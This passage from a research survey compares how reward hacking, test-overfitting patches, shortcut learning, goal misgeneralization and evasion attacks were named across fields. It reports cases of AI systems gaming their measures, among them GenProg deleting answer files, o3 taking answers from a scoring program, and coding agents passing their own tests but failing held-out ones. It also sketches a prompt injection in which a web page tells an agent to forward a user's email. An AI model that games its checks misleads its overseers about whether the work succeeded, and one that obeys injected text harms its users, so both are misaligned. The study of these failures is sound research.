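where $\Phi$ is any function of the state, such as closeness to the goal, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts future rewards. They proved that the best behavior is then the same with the extra reward as without it. It is easiest to see why when $\gamma = 1$. On a closed loop, each state's $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, so the total is zero and circling earns nothing.

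The best-known case is an agent that Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI trained to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game. They described it in a December 2016 post, *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild*. People play the game to finish the race, but it awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20 percent more than human players on average.

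The boat and the bicycle show the same symptom and fairly clearly have the same cause, which is that a loop through the same states earns a positive reward. The 1999 remedy should also work for the boat if someone treats finishing the race as the real goal and replaces the points with a function of progress along the course. It would not help with Sims's creatures, because falling over is not a loop.

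### Names from AI safety

The name "reward hacking" became established through *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues published in June 2016, six months before the post about the boat. The paper lists reward hacking among five research problems and illustrates it with an imaginary cleaning robot that is rewarded when it sees no mess, and so might switch off its own vision. It also discusses Goodhart's law and borrows an example from evolutionary computation, in which an evolved circuit that was supposed to generate a regular signal instead picked up radio emissions from a nearby computer. Amodei and his colleagues therefore knew of the earlier work in those two literatures and were not rediscovering it. The term has since acquired a second, wider meaning.

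In 2018, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind used the term "specification gaming" for a public list of examples. In a 2020 DeepMind post, *Specification Gaming: The Flip Side of AI Ingenuity*, Krakovna and colleagues defined the term as behavior that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. In one example, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the robot learned to turn the red block upside down instead.

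This is very close to what happened with Krcah's second fitness function. One project used evolution and the other reinforcement learning, but the same flaw in the measurement caused both failures. Each measure followed the height of a part that started at the bottom, so turning the object over earned a high score. Measuring the height of whichever point is lowest at that moment should fix both.

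### Text written for the metric

In text generation, the proxy was usually an overlap score such as BLEU or ROUGE. In the mid-2010s, researchers began using reinforcement learning to train systems directly on these scores. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Romain Paulus, Caiming Xiong and Richard Socher, 2017) applied this method to summarization. Compared with ordinary training, training on ROUGE alone raised the main ROUGE score from 38.30 to 41.16, but human ratings of readability fell from 6.76 to 4.18 out of 10. A summary can score well on ROUGE by containing the right words and short phrases, even if it is hard to read. Combining the ROUGE reward with the ordinary training objective gave a smaller gain in ROUGE and the best readability of the three methods. The problem was milder in Google's 2016 neural translation system, where similar training added about one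 BLEU point for English–French but human raters did not find the translations better.

Translation researchers now call a related problem *metric bias*. As Kovacs and colleagues described in 2024, a system that picks whichever candidate translation a metric scores highest will look better on that metric than it does to human judges. This can happen even if the system was never trained on the metric.

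### Patches that pass the tests

*Automated program repair* searches for a *patch*, a change that removes a fault from a program. GenProg, the best-known early system, used evolutionary computation. It deleted code or copied in code from elsewhere in the program, ran the altered programs on a suite of tests, and made new variants from those that passed the most.

Lehman and colleagues' collection includes examples from automated software repair. In one, researchers gave GenProg a faulty sorting program and tests that checked whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which the tests counted as sorted. In another, the tests compared each program's output with stored files of correct answers. One candidate program deleted the files, and the tests then gave perfect scores to all the candidates.

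In 2015, two groups measured how common the problem was. GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. For *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues ran and read the patches from GenProg and two similar systems. They called a patch *plausible* if it gave the right output on every test in the suite and *correct* if it removed the defect.

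| System | Defects reported as repaired | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali (deletes code only) | – | 27 | 3 |

The table shows two kinds of failure. Most of GenProg's reported repairs were not plausible, because some test scripts checked only that the program ended without reporting an error, whatever its output. Qi and colleagues called such checks "weak proxies". The remaining patches passed the tests, but nearly all were wrong. Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality, such as removing a block of code or inserting an early exit. Some patches from the systems in the table also introduced new security vulnerabilities.

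Qi and colleagues built Kali to test how well a system could do by only removing functionality. It matched or beat the others on both counts, which suggests that their more elaborate searches had added little. They also reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed its bad patches. It then produced no patches, probably because it could rarely construct a correct one. A newer system's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those patches.

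The other group, Smith, Barr and colleagues, used small programs so that they could test them more thoroughly (*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, 2015). They collected 998 faulty student programs from six assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated automatically from a model solution. They gave the repair systems the instructor's suite and kept the other for evaluation. The median GenProg patch passed every test it was built to pass but only 75 percent of the held-out ones. When a program already passed most of its tests, a patch was more likely to break something than to fix something.

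They called this *overfitting*, openly borrowing the term from machine learning, where it means fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. The students overfitted too, and the difference between them and the repair systems was not statistically significant. Patches built from fuller test suites did better, but trimming the patches to the essential edits did not help. One of the two systems in this study, TrpAutoRepair, is the system Qi and colleagues call RSRepair. Its developers had published it under both names, so a reader could easily mistake its results for evidence about two systems.

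Le, Thung and colleagues (2018), in *Overfitting in Semantics-Based Automated Program Repair*, report the same problem in semantics-based repair, which works out a patch by logical analysis of the program rather than by random edits like GenProg's.

### One bug, two tests, several names

Smith and colleagues print one student's attempt at `med`, a function that should return the median of three numbers. It works except when the first number is the largest and the third is the median, when it never reaches a return statement. GenProg had six tests for this program, including `med(0, 2, 1)` and `med(2, 0, 1)`, which should both return 1. The student's program passed the first and failed the second.

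One of GenProg's patches removed a condition from the student's first check and added this rule after it:

```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The program now returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. This gives the right answer for `med(2, 0, 1)`. None of the other five tests meets that condition, so the change does not affect them, and the program passes them too.

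| Call | Correct answer | Student's program | After the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| `med(0, 2, 1)`, seen by GenProg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `med(2, 0, 1)`, seen by GenProg | 1 | nothing returned | 1 |
| `med(6, 2, 8)`, held out | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| `med(8, 6, 2)`, held out | 6 | 6 | 2 |

Three different numbers can be arranged in three ways that make the second smaller than the first. The student's program handles two of these correctly and fails on the third. The patched program handles only the third correctly, so it passes more of GenProg's tests but gives more wrong answers.

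On another run with the same tests, GenProg produced a patch that returns the third number if none of the earlier checks applies. This patch is correct for every input, but the six tests cannot distinguish it from the bad one. Smith and colleagues fault the correct patch for keeping the student's checks for equal numbers, which they call incorrect. Those checks are right, because if two of three numbers are equal, their shared value is the median. The human judgment used as the reference can also be wrong, even for a function of about ten lines.

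A repair researcher would call the bad patch *plausible but overfitting*. An AI safety researcher could call it a *reward hack*, since the number of tests passed is effectively GenProg's reward. In September 2026, *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a study of repair by language models, added the term *repair hallucination*, which would also cover this patch.

Researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to repair 832 bugs in Java programs, then compared 812 of the attempts by hand with the developers' own repairs. They found repair hallucinations in 72.7 percent of those attempts. The term includes patches that do not compile or that fail the tests, which are not reward hacks because they earn no reward. Overfitting patches, which pass the tests without correctly fixing the bug, made up 16.38 percent of the hallucinations, or about 12 percent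 of the attempts examined.

Even among these overfitting patches, few were clearly tricks. Cai and colleagues count only 12 cases in their separate category for patches that pass using a narrow rule tailored to the failing test. They note that overfitting patches may also contain errors, such as changing the wrong part of the program or repairing only part of the fault, which can go unnoticed when the tests cover too little. Calling all overfitting patches reward hacks would group ordinary mistakes with special-casing.

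The repair stories in fact involve at least three different causes:

- The bad median patch passed because there were too few tests.
- The empty list passed because the tests checked the wrong property. A thousand more tests of whether the output was in order would have accepted it too.
- The program that deleted the answer files interfered with the scoring itself.

The name given to a failure can lead researchers to different solutions. "Overfitting" suggests adding more tests of the same kind, which helps only when a system has fit the particular tests used to score it, while "reward hacking" suggests repairing or protecting the measure.

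Extra tests can introduce new errors. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes UnsatGuided, a system that generates additional tests automatically. It reduced new breakages in 16 of 19 relevant cases. Among cases where the original patch had only partly fixed the bug, it improved two and made two worse. The generated tests take their expected answers from the faulty program, so they can enforce the behavior that needs to change.

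### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

Language-model agents now do much of this work. A typical agent reads a description of a problem, searches the code, writes a test that reproduces the problem, edits the program and runs the test again. Researchers often evaluate agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects with tests hidden from the agent.

Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) recorded what five agents did on these problems (*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability*). For two of them, they counted how often a patch passed the agent's own test but failed the benchmark's. The rate was 17 to 26 percent for SWE-agent, which decides its own next step, and 4 to 5 percent for Agentless, which follows a fixed sequence of steps. They suggest that the fixed sequence checks patches more reliably. That is plausible,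 but two systems are few to generalize from, and the underlying models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, are several generations old.

Ceka and colleagues' "overfitting" also differs from the overfitting described in 2015. Qi and colleagues treated the project's test suite as the proxy and asked whether the patches that passed it were correct. Ceka and colleagues treat the benchmark's tests as the standard and the agent's own test as the proxy. An incorrect patch that passes the benchmark's tests would count as a failure in the first study and a success in the second.

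Wu and colleagues' November 2026 audit covers 33 studies of how people check patches. It does not combine their failure rates, because the studies start from different sets of patches and apply different standards. The table below shows some of the audit's figures for coding agents. The first two rows come from one study, which used 449 problems.

| Patches had already passed | Further check | Failed the check |
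|---|---|---|
| Model-written tests (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | Withheld benchmark tests | 50 of 229 (21.8%) |
| Model-written tests (GPT-4o) | Withheld benchmark tests | 58 of 176 (33.0%) |
| Benchmark tests (three systems) | All available developer tests | 68 of 877 (7.8%) |
| Benchmark tests (many submissions) | Strengthened tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) |

In the study behind the first two rows, the models also revised their patches in response to the tests they could see. After revision, 22 more patches from each model passed the visible tests, but the number that also passed the withheld tests rose only from 179 to 187 for Claude and from 118 to 127 for GPT-4o. Passing the visible tests became a less reliable sign of a working patch, as the share of passing patches that failed the withheld tests rose to 25.5 percent for Claude and 35.9 percent for GPT-4o.

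The 877 patches in the third row show how uncertain the reference can be. The same researchers generated new inputs and found that 260 of the patches behaved differently from the developers' fixes. They inspected 77 of these by hand and judged 22 incorrect and 4 correct, but could not decide about the other 51. Different behavior is not always wrong, since the problem description may allow more than one solution. Tests can also be too strict, so a patch can fail one without exploiting anything. According to Wu and colleagues, an OpenAI audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified problems found tests that required details absent from the description.

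AI safety researchers have measured a narrower kind of failure. In June 2025, the evaluation organization METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30 percent) at a set of AI research tasks, for example by taking the correct answer from the scoring program. On a larger and more varied set of tasks, it cheated in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. The model could often see the scoring code in the first set, which probably explains much of the difference. METR's cases resemble the deleted answer files more than the median patch, so its 30 percent and the 33 percent in the table measure different failures, even though the figures are similar.

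### Citations between repair and AI safety

Qi and colleagues released their results as a technical report in February 2015, sixteen months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Their paper became well known in its own field, and in June 2025 they gave the most-influential-paper talk at ISSTA, a software testing conference.

In recent work on repair, Cai and colleagues cite both 2015 papers and say that they follow the earlier work on overfitting, so "repair hallucination" is a deliberate renaming and not a rediscovery. They take the general idea of hallucination from research on text generation. Their review of related work covers repair, hallucination and coding agents, but not reward hacking. Wu and colleagues warn that a system which generates many candidates has more chances to find one that "exploits an incomplete judge", which is close to a definition of reward hacking. Yet none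 of the 40 titles in their reference list mentions reward hacking or specification gaming. This suggests that the audit drew little on that literature, although checking titles is a crude test because a paper can discuss a subject without naming it in the title.

AI safety researchers have picked up at least the anecdotes from program repair. Krakovna's collection includes GenProg's empty list and the deleted answer files. Lehman and colleagues also tell these stories, and their co-authors include Stephanie Forrest and Westley Weimer, who helped develop GenProg. But their account calls GenProg "often successful" and says that better fitness functions eventually led to properly repaired programs. It does not mention that, three years earlier, Qi and colleagues had found that GenProg correctly patched 2 of 105 defects, so a reader who knew program repair only from this account would not learn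 how common failure was.

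## Case histories: wrong cues and deliberately altered inputs

The neural networks that were supposed to tell food from poison learned to alternate their responses instead, relying on a cue their trainers had supplied by accident. Researchers in computer vision, NLP, imitation learning and AI safety have all described failures like this, mostly under different names. Someone who knows what a system relies on can also fool it on purpose, as spammers do when they misspell the words a filter looks for. Security researchers were studying such alterations about ten years before vision researchers began calling them "adversarial examples".

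### Recognizing the dataset

By 2011, vision researchers were training and testing recognition systems on about a dozen popular photograph datasets. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a photograph came from, using 1,000 images from each. It was right for 39 percent of new images, against 8 percent for guessing. Some of this was unsurprising, since some datasets had more city streets and others more countryside. But with cropped pictures of cars from five datasets, the classifier was still right 61 percent of the time, against 20 percent for guessing. One dataset had more side views, and another had more racing cars.

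They also trained car classifiers on one of six datasets at a time and tested each on all six. The average score was 53.4 percent on images from the training dataset and 27.5 percent on images from the others. For people, however, a classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7 percent on ImageNet's images but averaged 33.9 percent on the other datasets, because two of those were much easier. A change in score between datasets therefore reflects both the classifier's reliance on cues specific to its training dataset and the difficulty of the new test.

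Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the naming game with modern networks and three huge image collections from the web. Their network named the correct dataset for 84.7 percent of new images, against 33.3 percent for guessing. As a control, they randomly divided a single dataset into parts, and with enough images the network could no longer learn to tell the parts apart. The differences between datasets are therefore real, and larger collections have not removed them. But this shows only that the cues exist, and a system trained to recognize cars might not use them.

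### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unconscious movements by its questioners. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that also relied on an unintended cue to recognize horses in images. It was trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, one of the datasets that Torralba and Efros had tested. About a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag in the lower left corner naming the photograph's source. When the researchers divided the classifier's score among the pixels of each image, they found that most of the score for many horse pictures came from that corner.

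Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the classifier's decision, and pasting it into a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from "car" to "horse". This is better evidence than a drop between datasets, because the experimenters changed only the cue. Removing the tag hardly affected the output of a neural network trained on the same pictures. So models don't always use a cue that is present in their training data, and this difference between the two models didn't show in their test scores, which were excellent for both.

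*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) reports similar failures in models that learn from images without task labels. The researchers combined 2,597 chest X-rays from before Covid-19 with 535 from a newer collection, and trained a Covid-19 classifier on the output of a medical image model called PubMedCLIP. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6 percent. It was right about every older X-ray, but wrongly flagged 40 percent of the newer ones that did not show the disease. PubMedCLIP had treated two X-rays as similar when both had text printed on them.

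Kauffmann and colleagues blame the learning method more than the data. One reason they give is that CLIP, a general image model, matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while two models trained by other methods relied on the truck. But CLIP was also trained on different images, so the data could also explain the difference.

### Answering without the evidence

In *natural language inference*, a system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers gave crowd workers a premise and asked them to write one hypothesis of each kind. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, the contradiction was that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

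Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises. It labeled 67.0 percent of the SNLI test set correctly, while always giving the most common answer scored 34.3 percent. The workers who wrote the hypotheses had often created a contradiction by adding a negation, and an implied sentence by using a more general word, such as "animal" for "dog". The word "cat" was also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described dogs.

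Gururangan and colleagues then tested three leading systems that read both sentences. The best system correctly answered 93.4 percent of the examples that the classifier that never saw the premise had answered correctly, and 72.7 percent of the rest. The gap suggests that these systems used the same cues, although the remaining examples may also be harder for other reasons.

*Visual question answering* has a close counterpart, in which a system answers questions about a picture without using the picture. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017), in *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, report that one such system scored 48.23 percent on a standard dataset, while the winner of a 2016 competition, which used the pictures, scored 60.97 percent. To test how much systems relied on common answers, they redistributed the questions so that the usual answers differed between training and testing. For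 example, "white" was a frequent answer to "What color…?" in training, but "black" was the most frequent in the test.

| System | Original split | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.23% | 20.16% |
| Stacked attention network | 55.86% | 26.88% |
| 2016 competition winner | 60.97% | 34.39% |

The drops show that the systems used answer frequencies, but the test is deliberately harsh and would also penalize a person who looked carefully at a blurred plate and then guessed "white" because most plates are. Newer architectures did not solve the problem. *Reassessing Evaluation Practices in Visual Question Answering* (2022) reports drops of at least 22 percent on a version of this dataset for every Transformer model tested.

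Gururangan and colleagues cite earlier work on visual question answering and say its findings match theirs, so this was not a rediscovery across those two subfields. They do not cite Torralba and Efros. Within language inference alone, *HypoNLI* (2020) lists "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as names for the same phenomenon and uses a fourth, "hypothesis-only bias".

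Gururangan and colleagues suggested that the cues came from crowd workers taking shortcuts in a dull task. Results in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), where language models wrote the hypotheses, make this explanation look incomplete. A classifier trained on SNLI without seeing the premises correctly labeled 72 percent of SNLI's own examples and 88 percent of those written by GPT-4. Workers' shortcuts don't directly explain the cues in GPT-4's examples, though GPT-4 may have learned the same habits from human text.

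Removing the cues does not guarantee a useful test either. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) introduced a harder dataset on which models that read only the hypothesis did poorly. But in two of its three rounds, a strong model that read both sentences did little better than one that read only the hypothesis.

### The brake light

In *imitation learning*, a system learns to act by copying an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera shows both the road and a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. In the recordings, a driver who is already braking usually keeps braking, so the light predicts the next action very well. A system trained on them can learn to brake only when the light is on. When that system drives, the light stays off until it brakes, so the system never starts braking.

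To test this, de Haan and colleagues added a record of the previous action to the inputs of several standard control tasks. In the video game *Pong*, for instance, they printed it as a small number in the corner of the screen. Systems with this extra information predicted the expert's actions at least as well as systems without it. But they either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well when they took control, or failed completely.

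They also reprint results from Wang and colleagues, who trained a simulated car with and without information about its own recent path.

| Input | Prediction error on new recordings | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With recent path | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The car with more information predicted the expert's actions better but drove worse, although the collision counts varied so much between runs that they are weak evidence on their own. De Haan and colleagues contributed the causal explanation, and they credit Wang and others with observing the symptom earlier.

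Unlike the horse tag, the brake light depends on the system's own past actions, so the system itself causes the change in conditions that makes it fail. This overlaps with the problem of small errors that accumulate when a model acts on its own earlier output.

This failure also has several names. De Haan and colleagues put "causal confusion" in their title but mostly write "causal misidentification", and *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021) addresses an "inertia problem" in self-driving cars. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes causal confusion in a different setting, three robot tasks with reward functions learned from people's preferences.

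*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) discusses causal confusion together with "causal delusion", a term from 2021. It treats the brake light as an instance of a general model in which a hidden factor, such as a hazard on the road, causes both the braking and the light. It claims a shared mathematical structure but not a shared remedy, and it stresses that the practical problems in the earlier papers differ from its own. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) says the same in nearly identical words, so the two count as one judgment.

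### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play *CoinRun*, a video game that rewards it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they put it elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end, still dodging enemies and jumping over obstacles. Placing the coin at random in 2 percent of the training levels made the failure much rarer. A separate paper, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), replicated the result. It also found that if the coin's position varied within the last fifth of the level during training, the agent could find it anywhere.

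Langosco and colleagues first called the problem "objective robustness failure", but later adopted "goal misgeneralization" from the other paper, partly to avoid having two terms for the same phenomenon. Few other researchers in these histories gave up their own term for that reason. Langosco and colleagues also cite Torralba and Efros and the work on shortcuts, so they knew they were extending an older line of research.

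### Shortcut learning as a common name

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of grouping these failures. They give the example of a network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. The network does well on new images arranged the same way but guesses at chance level when the stars and moons move, because it has learned their positions instead of their shapes.

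They sort decision rules by the tests they pass. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on new ones from the same source. A *shortcut* also works on those new examples but fails when conditions change. The intended rule passes all three tests. The bad median patch was overfitted in this sense, since it failed other tests of the same kind.

Geirhos and colleagues include dataset bias, the Clever Hans effect and annotation artifacts among the names for this failure. They also point to older names outside machine learning, such as "unintended cue learning" in animal psychology. In one unpublished experiment, rats seemed to distinguish colors they should barely have been able to see, until the researchers realized the rats were smelling the paint.

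The grouping works well for the horse tag, the premise-blind classifier and the visual questions, because in each case a rule passes the ordinary test but does much worse when the cue no longer predicts the right answer. It also covers the brake light and the coin, which the paper does not discuss. Some of its other members fit less well. Covariate shift, for example, is a change in conditions that can expose a shortcut, but a model without a shortcut can also encounter it.

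Geirhos and colleagues also count reward hacking as shortcut learning, citing a program that paused *Tetris* so that it could never lose. Lapuschkin and colleagues discuss the horse tag alongside an agent that nudged a virtual pinball table so that the ball scored points forever. But the pinball agent will keep getting a high score in the game it learned on until someone changes the rules, whereas the *CoinRun* agent scores badly as soon as the coin moves, although its reward function was correct. Langosco and colleagues make the same distinction. Calling both failures shortcuts risks a jingle, where one name covers two different problems, because fixing the pinball agent requires a better reward and fixing the *CoinRun* agent requires more varied training.

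Even among the clear cases, the cues have different origins, including photographers' tags, crowd workers' habits and a car's own past actions, and this affects the remedies. An engineer can crop out a tag, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes, where it would become a new cue. De Haan and colleagues had their system try different subsets of its inputs, by acting on them or consulting the expert, to find which ones mattered. That works for a system that can act and observe the results, but it can't be done with a collection of photographs.

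### A wrong goal or a wrong cue

Langosco and colleagues accept that goal misgeneralization is one kind of failure under changed conditions, but argue that earlier work had mostly missed a distinction among such failures. An agent in unfamiliar surroundings may lose its abilities and get stuck, or it may keep them and pursue the wrong goal. The second failure could be more dangerous, because a capable agent can do much more harm than a helpless one.

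They also give the distinction a formal test. Let $\tau$ be the agent's path through the environment. They compare $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, the probability of that path averaged over agents pursuing different goals, with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability averaged over fixed rules with no goal. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the reward is low and yet, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau).$$

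In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the goal's old location came from a goal-directed agent. The probability was 0.07 for the path of an agent that got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so the researchers had to infer the goal in *CoinRun* from the agent's behavior.

That inference is shakier, because the agent might have been moving right or heading for the wall at the end of the level. To test this, they made the wall passable, and the agent went through it in all 114 trials that reached it, which suggests it was moving right. But the part of the system that estimates future reward gave its highest value just before the wall. "The agent's goal" is therefore at best a loose description, since two parts of the system point to different targets.

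The distinction is weak as a claim about causes. The agent ran to the right for much the same reason that the classifier relied on a tag. Two features occurred together in training, and nothing in the reward or the labels favored the intended one. A vision researcher would suggest varying the coin's position as the remedy. The horse classifier also kept an ability, since it still detected tags accurately when they appeared on cars.

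Another of their experiments supports the distinction better. An agent earned rewards for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half were useless. In training, keys had been a means to the reward as well as a sign of it. A classifier that only labels pictures does nothing really comparable to pursuing a means as if it were the end. The safety researchers' term therefore identifies a difference in symptoms and consequences that "shortcut learning" leaves out, even if the cause is largely the same.

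### Spam filters and the linear case

Pasting a tag into a picture of a Ferrari turned a known shortcut into a way of fooling the classifier. Security researchers use the term *evasion attack* for altering an input so that a trained system misjudges it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces research on the topic to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues studied how spammers could get past a filter. Lowd and Meek followed soon afterwards, and in 2006 Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether they corrupt the training data or only later inputs. A 2007 workshop at NIPS (now NeurIPS) covered the subject.

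These early attacks targeted linear filters, which give each word a weight and add the weights up:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the email and 0 if it does not. Suppose the filter blocks any email with a score above zero, the starting value $b$ is $-1$, and an email contains "pills" (weight 3) and "free" (weight 2). Its score is 4. If the spammer writes "pi11s" instead, the score falls to 1. Adding "agenda", a word from ordinary office email with a weight of $-2.5$, brings it to $-1.5$, and the email gets through. The spammer does best by starting with the words whose weights are largest in either direction. Before 2010, researchers were already proposing filters with more even weights, which force a spammer to change more words.

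Many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers would be safer than linear ones. In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked a nonlinear detector of malicious PDF files, and their most aggressive method succeeded for only 0.025 percent of the files. They suggested that the nonlinearity protected the detector. Biggio and Roli consider this a mistake, because the attack suited linear classifiers and was too simple for nonlinear ones.

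Later that year, Biggio, Roli and others published an attack designed for nonlinear classifiers, including neural networks. It uses the *gradient*, which shows how much the score would change if each input changed slightly, and so does the job that the weights do in the linear case. The attack looks for an altered input $x'$ that solves

$$\min_{x'} f(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le d_{\max},$$

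where $f$ is the score for "malicious" and $d$ measures the size of the change. They used it against malware detectors and also on images of handwritten digits. It worked even when the attacker knew only the type of classifier, trained a substitute on similar data and attacked that instead.

### Whether the vision researchers rediscovered it

Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in a preprint at the end of 2013, which became a conference paper in 2014. They were trying to understand what deep image networks had learned, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer:

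$$\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x') \ne \text{label}(x).$$

The two problems have the same mathematical form, but with the goal and the limit swapped. If an attacker solves the first problem repeatedly while gradually raising $d_{\max}$, the attack first succeeds at the distance that solves the second.

Biggio and Roli argue that later research on deep networks kept "re-discovering well-known phenomena", and that many papers wrongly date the field to 2014. They have a stake in this claim, since they belong to the older community and produced many of the overlooked results. But they describe the central result as two "parallel" gradient-based discoveries that began from different premises. Gourdeau's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023), also describes them as independent. The two papers appeared within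 months of each other, so they are one of Merton's multiples, and neither group could have saved the other much time.

The security researchers did not know in 2004 what Szegedy and colleagues later found, either. By Biggio and Roli's own account, some of them still believed in 2013 that nonlinear classifiers resisted evasion. Szegedy and colleagues expected that changing a network's answer would take visible changes to the object or its background, and were surprised that almost imperceptible ones were enough. By contrast, the recipient of an altered spam email can usually see the odd spelling, even though the email has to remain readable.

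The linear formula helps to explain both cases. If an attacker shifts every input by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ in the most harmful direction, the score moves by $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$. For an image with 100,000 pixel values, weights that average 0.01 in absolute value and a shift of 1 percent of the brightness range, the score moves by $100{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 10$. A spammer moves the score with a few large changes instead of many small ones. The older work contained this arithmetic, but nobody seems to have concluded from it that tiny changes to an image could add up to a large change in the score.

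The finding that attacks transfer between models was also partly new. Biggio and colleagues had shown that an attack built on one classifier could work on another of the same type, trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues found that their altered images also fooled networks with different designs, which suggested that the weakness was not specific to one model.

The case for rediscovery is stronger for work published after 2014. Biggio and Roli say that researchers on deep networks independently reinvented two already published methods, attacks through substitute classifiers and an iterative gradient method, as well as some defenses. These claims rest mainly on Biggio and Roli's own reading of the literature, but the gap of several years rules out simultaneous discovery.

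The two communities' problems also differ in practice. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain*, point out that an attacker can change any pixel and still have a valid picture, while changing one byte of a malicious program may stop it from working. The idea of a "small" change may not make sense for software, since brown can be made slightly darker but a command to write a file has no slightly different version. Image research often involves no real attacker, whereas malware authors lose money if their programs get caught. This affects what researchers measure. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image, which shows how sensitive the network is. Biggio and Roli argue that a security test should instead assume an attacker who uses any change within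 the allowed limits to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer.

Geirhos and colleagues connect the two histories by arguing that adversarial examples result at least partly from shortcuts. On this view, networks use patterns that predict the answer in the training images but that people cannot see, and an attacker alters those patterns. The horse tag would then be a visible case of the same problem. Shortcuts may not explain every adversarial example, because a tiny alteration could also exploit a flaw in the network that is unrelated to any predictive pattern in the data.

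Prompt injection, a term from 2022, fits this family even more loosely. An attacker might put a sentence in a web page that tells a language-model agent to forward its user's email. This meets a broad definition of evasion, since someone has altered an input to make a trained system misbehave. But the sentence can be long and visible, and the agent may interpret it correctly. The agent fails because it treats text from a stranger as an instruction from its user. Weighting features more evenly, as in a spam filter, or reducing sensitivity to small input changes, as in an image network, would not prevent this.

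## Counts of names and definitions in the literature

Systematic counts can give a rough estimate of how often researchers use several names for one failure, or one name for several. Case histories can't, because people write them when something interesting has happened. Some researchers start with a word, such as "hallucination", and collect what people mean by it, while others start with a description of a failure and collect what people call it. Both kinds of count can show how far a word has spread and how inconsistently people use it, but showing that two failures have the same cause takes an experiment.

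### Definitions of "hallucination"

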